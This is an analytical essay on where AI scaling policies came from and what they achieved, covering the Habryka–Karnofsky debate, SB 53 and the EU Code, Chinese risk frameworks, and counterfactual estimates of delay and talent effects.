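Habryka thought that people worried about AI had put too much effort into scaling policies, and that they had produced hardly any regulation. In his view, compute thresholds were the only ones that ever had much chance of becoming a basis for policy. Nobody had worked out how a capability test result could trigger government action. He had seen no move towards if-then commitments in American state or federal law. The EU's AI Act seemed closer to direct regulation to him, because it imposes duties on all frontier developers from the day it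 applies, not only after a model passes a test.

Karnofsky replied that significant elements of SB 53 and the EU Code look like policy built around scaling policies, while attempts to slow AI down deliberately had got nowhere. He also pointed to a broader approach that had spread through laws and company practice, in which developers test for present dangers, apply safeguards and are open about both. But he had already conceded in an essay on the revision that much of the most promising regulation consists of a requirement to have something like a scaling policy, and that no law had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

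The two men were therefore partly talking about different things, and the clauses support what each said about his own subject. ARC Evals listed five components of a good scaling policy in September 2023, and SB 53 has a counterpart to most of them.

| ARC Evals' component | Counterpart in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Limits | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the company sets |
| Protections | Mitigations, and security for unreleased weights |
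| Evaluation | Assessments against the thresholds, with use of third parties |
| Response | Review of risks before deployment or extensive internal use, but no duty to pause |
| Accountability | Internal governance, and publication of changes with reasons |

Four of these components would appear in almost any standard for managing industrial risk, so the match alone is weak evidence that California took them from ARC Evals. SB 53's provision that a company's thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" is more telling. That permission would be unnecessary unless some companies already used tiers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Together with the finding about industry best practice, it shows that the drafters had the companies' existing policies in mind and wrote the law to fit them.

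Habryka is right about if-then commitments in the strict sense, at least in the United States. Under SB 53, a company's computation and revenue determine whether it has the main duties. Once a company is covered, its models' capabilities trigger a safeguard only if its own framework provides for one. This restrains companies little, as Anthropic showed when it revised its scaling policy less than five months after SB 53 became law and dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it doesn't rely on the scaling policy to comply.

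Some Anthropic staff agree with Habryka on this point. Drake Thomas, an employee whom *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes at length, wrote that the early commitments were meant to make governments more likely to turn such rules into law, and that they "ultimately failed at doing so". He blamed changing political will, limited uptake by other companies and the difficulty of specifying precise thresholds years ahead. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the original policy, wrote in the same discussion as Karnofsky that scaling policies were now extremely unlikely to become regulation. Both men had reason to want the policy to look successful, which makes their admissions more believable than the company's general claim to have informed the laws.

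The EU Code is the best case for Karnofsky's influence. Its signatories agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, and they define risk tiers by capability. Together these terms come close to an if-then commitment. The nearest precedent is a similarly worded promise that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit, fourteen months before the Code. The company policies could have influenced the Code through that promise. The Code's testing requirements don't need this explanation, because the AI Act already called for evaluations. A participant in another online discussion, defending the Code, gave the Act as the main reason the Code mentions evaluations.

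Four sources say that the laws grew out of company policies, but they are not fully independent. Anthropic made the claim on 24 February 2026, and Karnofsky, who works there, made a similar one in the discussion that followed. Williams and Freund made it in an analysis of Anthropic's revision, for which they thanked Markus Anderljung, first author of the July 2023 paper, for comments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* repeats it while summarising Anthropic's own assessment. None of the four cites anyone who drafted the laws. The finding in SB 53 is stronger evidence than all of them, because legislators adopted it before Anthropic had claimed any credit.

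### From the laws back to the companies

By late 2025, wording was also passing from laws and codes into material for company frameworks. METR's November 2025 template for these frameworks marks which passages derive from the EU Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A company that fills in the template will therefore produce a framework containing legal language supplied by METR, which helped to invent such frameworks. In December, METR added guidance from the Code and SB 53 to its comparison of company policies.

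Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 policy revision that its new list of public but non-binding safety goals "borrows from the transparency approach" it had been advocating for legislation. The risk reports it promised also had a legal precedent, since SB 53 already required large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Williams and Freund found the contents of Anthropic's reports broadly consistent with SB 53 and the EU Code. If a company policy was written after September 2025, its similarity to a law is therefore poor evidence that the law came from the company.

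California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, which now rests on the 10^26 figure. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with advice from industry, academics and others. It reports to the legislature, so the sources of any new figure may be better documented than those of the current one.

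## What would have happened without the proposed originators

Anthropic took the framework for its scaling policy from work that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were doing, and this is one of the best-supported claims in the history of thresholds. It does not establish how much their work changed what Anthropic did, because Anthropic might have got the same idea from another source.

### Whom to imagine away

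Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would still have been consulting several parties about scaling policies in September 2023. OpenAI would probably still have been working on the framework that it said on 26 October was in development. The first company policy might then have appeared in December, three months later than it did.

The outcome is harder to judge if Christiano and ARC Evals are missing too, because the apparent substitutes might not have existed without them. Christiano co-wrote the May 2023 paper that shares seven authors with the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The UK government issued its own guidance, but British officials may have learned of responsible scaling from ARC Evals. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for if-then commitments in October, but they were still revising their paper after ARC Evals and Anthropic had published.

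The effect of an originator also has three parts: whether a policy appears, when it appears, and what form it takes. An originator can have little effect on a policy's date but a large effect on its content. If companies had worked mainly from the British guidance, for example, they might have published policies at about the same time but promised to tell the government when a model crossed a threshold, a promise Anthropic's first policy did not make. They would also have had less reason to test for self-replication, which was ARC's speciality.

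### Calculating an expected delay

An invented example shows how to put a number on the timing. Suppose that without the originator, a similar policy appears 6 months later with probability 0.6 and 18 months later with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.1, no such policy appears within 36 months. Counting that last case as a delay of 36 months gives:

expected delay = 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.1 × 36 = 12.6 months

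The most likely delay is only 6 months, but the less likely cases double the average. Other probabilities give very different answers.

| View of the substitutes | 6 months | 18 months | Not within 36 months | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is almost certainly ready | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 7.6 months |
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12.6 months |
| Good chance that nobody acts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 21.6 months |

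The expected delay is most sensitive to the chance that nobody acts. In the original example, moving 0.1 of probability from "6 months" to "18 months" adds 1.2 months, while moving it from "6 months" to "not within 36 months" adds 3. Extending the horizon to 60 months, with no policy in the added two years, raises the expected delay to 15 months, because the case where nobody acts then counts as 60 months instead of 36.

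A similar calculation applies to the policy's form. If a substitute policy had a 0.9 probability of appearing within 18 months and an even chance of including a promise to pause, the probability of having a policy with that promise by then would be only 0.45.

Citations can't be used to estimate any of these probabilities. Anthropic would have thanked ARC Evals for the framework whether ten other groups or none were about to publish something similar. The acknowledgement, however generous, therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether a substitute was ready. Multiple discovery is common in science, which is a reason to expect substitutes in general, but we can't infer from it how many months this one would have taken.

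### Chinese frameworks as a comparison

Better evidence would come from people who faced the same problem without contact with the 2023 network. Chinese organisations are the obvious candidates, since they build advanced models under a different government and have published several documents on severe AI risks since 2024. Their references and advisers show how separate they were from that network.

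The Chinese framework closest to a scaling policy comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. They released its first version in July 2025, 22 months after Anthropic's policy. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the accompanying technical report, sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require the developer to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The lab tested 18 models from Chinese and Western developers in seven risk areas. It found none in the red zone but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

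Shanghai AI Lab's if-then rule is not independent of earlier work. The lab cites 2023 work by Anthropic and METR in the opening lines of its introduction. Self-replication is one of its seven risk areas, and part of its testing software came from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The lab had acknowledged a link even earlier, in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, and proposed a "yellow line" to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level. This line was meant to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's. The paper took its red lines, including autonomous replication and help with weapons, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), those who signed the statement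 from the 2025 meeting included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the October 2023 paper on if-then commitments, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI.

Concordia AI has other ties to Western groups. In 2025 it held a workshop on AI crises with several partners, including Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, which had published Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments. These contacts do not prove that Western colleagues supplied the Chinese framework's ideas. But together with the citations, they make the framework weak evidence of what would have happened without the 2023 network.

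The framework has since passed to a Chinese developer, Z.AI, in a form altered to suit the way it releases models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) worked with Z.AI to adapt it to models whose weights anybody can download. They kept the red and yellow lines from the original framework's second version, but argued that tests before release should trigger at a lower level of danger, because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has released or monitor how people use them. They thanked outside reviewers and held one of their workshops with the research organisation FAR.AI.

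### Commitments without thresholds

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a set of safety commitments from an industry alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the commitments cover dedicated safety teams, testing, security for data and infrastructure, transparency, and research on frontier safety. Concordia AI found them similar in some respects to the Seoul commitments but noted that the Seoul text puts more weight on defining thresholds.

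These commitments are not independent either. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank that works with the alliance, asked the companies how they were carrying out the commitments. It referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it encouraged the companies to share their methods of evaluating risk. An updated version of the commitments appeared in July 2025 at a session organised by a new Chinese safety association. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The update calls for companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but does not define those risks.

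Three of the 17 companies, Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI, had promised to set thresholds and publish frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments seven months earlier. By November 2025 none of the three had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had failed to publish, including some outside China.

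The Chinese signatories had a text to work from, published examples to copy and a commitment to meet, but they produced no policy. The substitutes available in 2023, such as the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, might likewise have had little effect without a company willing to act on them. If willing companies were scarcer than ideas, Anthropic's decision to go first may have mattered more than who designed the framework. However, the Chinese companies faced different commercial and political pressures, so their example is only moderate evidence of what American companies would have done.

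### The least connected case

Of the candidates, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 first published in September 2024, has the fewest visible ties to the proposed originators. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the second version. Contributors included universities, research laboratories, technical organisations close to the government, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

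That version, published in September 2025, grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grade depends on how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A less capable system in a sensitive setting could therefore receive a higher grade than a more capable one doing harmless work, whereas under a scaling policy capability triggers the safeguards. The framework also suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, but regulators in each sector are to adapt the grades to their own fields.

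Sheehan and Singer compare the role of TC260's framework with that of a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, before any company had a scaling policy. They do not claim that TC260 copied the American document. Concordia AI reported that experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, commenting on the first version of TC260's framework, quoted Hinton's warnings and a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These experts may have had no part in the drafting, but people close to the project evidently followed the international discussion, so the framework was not entirely separate from it.

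In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 names the two earlier versions as the basis and warns that AI's tendency to improve itself could take development beyond human prediction and control. This shared concern about loss of control has not led the committee to adopt company-set thresholds as its main instrument. China relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

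The Chinese document is the least connected to the 2023 network and also among the least like a scaling policy. One explanation is that capability thresholds are less obvious than they now seem and would have been slow to appear without the network. Another is that a government able to impose standards has less need for voluntary promises from companies. We can't tell from the Chinese case which explanation is right, because China differs from the United States in both its contact with the network and its politics. But the case does weaken the assumption that anyone worried about dangerous AI would soon have written something like Anthropic's policy.

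### Did the policy make Anthropic's models harder to misuse?

In his essay on the 2026 revision of the RSP, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP". A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Karnofsky limited the claim to particular dangerous uses, such as helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, for which Anthropic runs especially strong classifiers.

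He described two ways the policy had this effect. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The policy also helped departments with different priorities work together. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and ensure that partners selling access to the models followed the same rules. A public goal, with an officer responsible for it, made it harder for any department to neglect the work.

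Karnofsky reported to that officer, so he had unusually good access to the facts, but he also had an interest in showing that such policies work. Even so, he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he reported less success elsewhere. Staff disagreed about whether the policy required protection against sophisticated insiders. Preparation for the next safety level lacked urgency because its goals seemed out of reach.

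These mixed results do not refute him, because he claimed that the policy was necessary for the resistance to jailbreaks, not that it would succeed everywhere. A company that reached similar resistance without such a policy would be stronger evidence against him. If Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks much better for uses the policy covered than for equally worrying uses it did not cover, the policy would be a plausible cause.

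Even if Karnofsky is right, he has shown only that a policy of this type mattered, and his phrase "something very much like" doesn't specify who had to originate it. A policy that Anthropic wrote alone, or based on British guidance, might have created the same pressure. Anthropic's leaders say they had discussed thresholds with Christiano since late 2022, so they might have written such a policy without ARC Evals.

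But a later policy would have left Anthropic less time to prepare its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, 20 months after adopting the policy. In the invented example, a 6-month delay would have left 14 months, probably enough for much of the work, while an 18-month delay would have left only two. The originator would therefore have made a large difference to these safeguards in the two less likely cases, which have a combined probability of 0.4, and perhaps little difference in the most likely one.

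### Did scaling policies draw talent from other work?

Oliver Habryka, almost certainly the critic with whom Karnofsky debated the laws, thought the policies had a large but less welcome effect. He argued that the decision to promote them had affected where people in AI safety worked more than any other single decision. He said that testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research became the most prestigious places to work, and that far fewer people tried to persuade policymakers directly that AI threatens human survival, or worked on measures that would slow its development immediately.

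Karnofsky replied that the emphasis on testing predated the idea of if-then commitments and had probably always attracted more resources. Tests have other uses, such as informing the public, so people could have had good reasons to work on them without believing in scaling policies. He also doubted that most people in AI safety worked on either tests or scaling policies.

Habryka accepted that METR had worked on tests first, but said this was before testing became fashionable. He recalled that scaling policies had seemed central to the case for METR and Apollo, both in conversations with people thinking of joining them and in grant evaluations. This is first-hand evidence about motives, though he was recalling the conversations some years later and they may not have been typical.

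Habryka also estimated that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic and that the company's policy had guided most of its safety efforts in 2024 and 2025. Karnofsky said this did not sound "remotely right" and distinguished between a policy that provides a framework for organising work and one without which the work would make no sense. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the proportions and estimated that the policy was responsible for about 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

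If his revised figure of 15% to 20% refers to safety work, and half of the field's talent was at Anthropic, the policy drove 7.5% to 10% of the field's work through Anthropic (0.5 × 0.15 to 0.5 × 0.20). This is well short of the majority he first suggested, but it leaves out any work the policy drove at METR, Apollo and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both inputs are one person's rough estimates. Some of the work, such as computer security, might also have gone ahead without the policy for commercial reasons.

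Even a correct figure would measure how much work the policy directed, not how much it took from something better, which depends on what the same people would otherwise have done. Habryka's preferred approach loses an engineer who might have lobbied for a moratorium on data centres, but not one who would have run similar tests under another name. If another group would have promoted nearly the same policies six months later, most of the talent would have moved anyway, and the originators would deserve a smaller share of the blame as well as the credit.

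### Records that could settle the claims

These disagreements persist partly because the participants are arguing from memory. Internal records could test each claim.

| Claim | Useful records | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Another company would soon have written a scaling policy | Dated drafts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds in a draft from before September 2023, with no input from ARC Evals |
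| TC260 reached its grading system independently | Meeting notes and reading lists from the drafting group | The five levels in a draft whose writers had not read company frameworks |
| Anthropic's policy made its models resist jailbreaks | Staffing plans and meeting notes on the classifiers | Managers who had turned the work down, then approved it because of ASL-3 |
| Scaling policies drew talent from other work | Hiring data and job offers that applicants declined | New staff at METR or Apollo who gave up other safety work because of the policies |

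Hiring data would need a comparison group. The field was growing after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so a rise in applications to METR after September 2023 would be weak evidence by itself. A much steeper rise at METR than at organisations studying, say, the inner workings of models would be stronger evidence. The applicants' reasons would still matter, because Karnofsky thinks testing was attracting people anyway.

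For governments, the most useful witnesses may be officials who considered other rules and rejected them. A British official could say whether the government would have asked for numerical limits on risk, a licence or nothing in its 2023 guidance if no company had been ready to publish a scaling policy. Notes from the meeting where officials rejected the alternative would be better evidence, since they may later remember their choice as inevitable. If the alternative was already in draft, that would also help show roughly when it would have been adopted, a date that is needed to calculate the expected delay and that citations can't provide.
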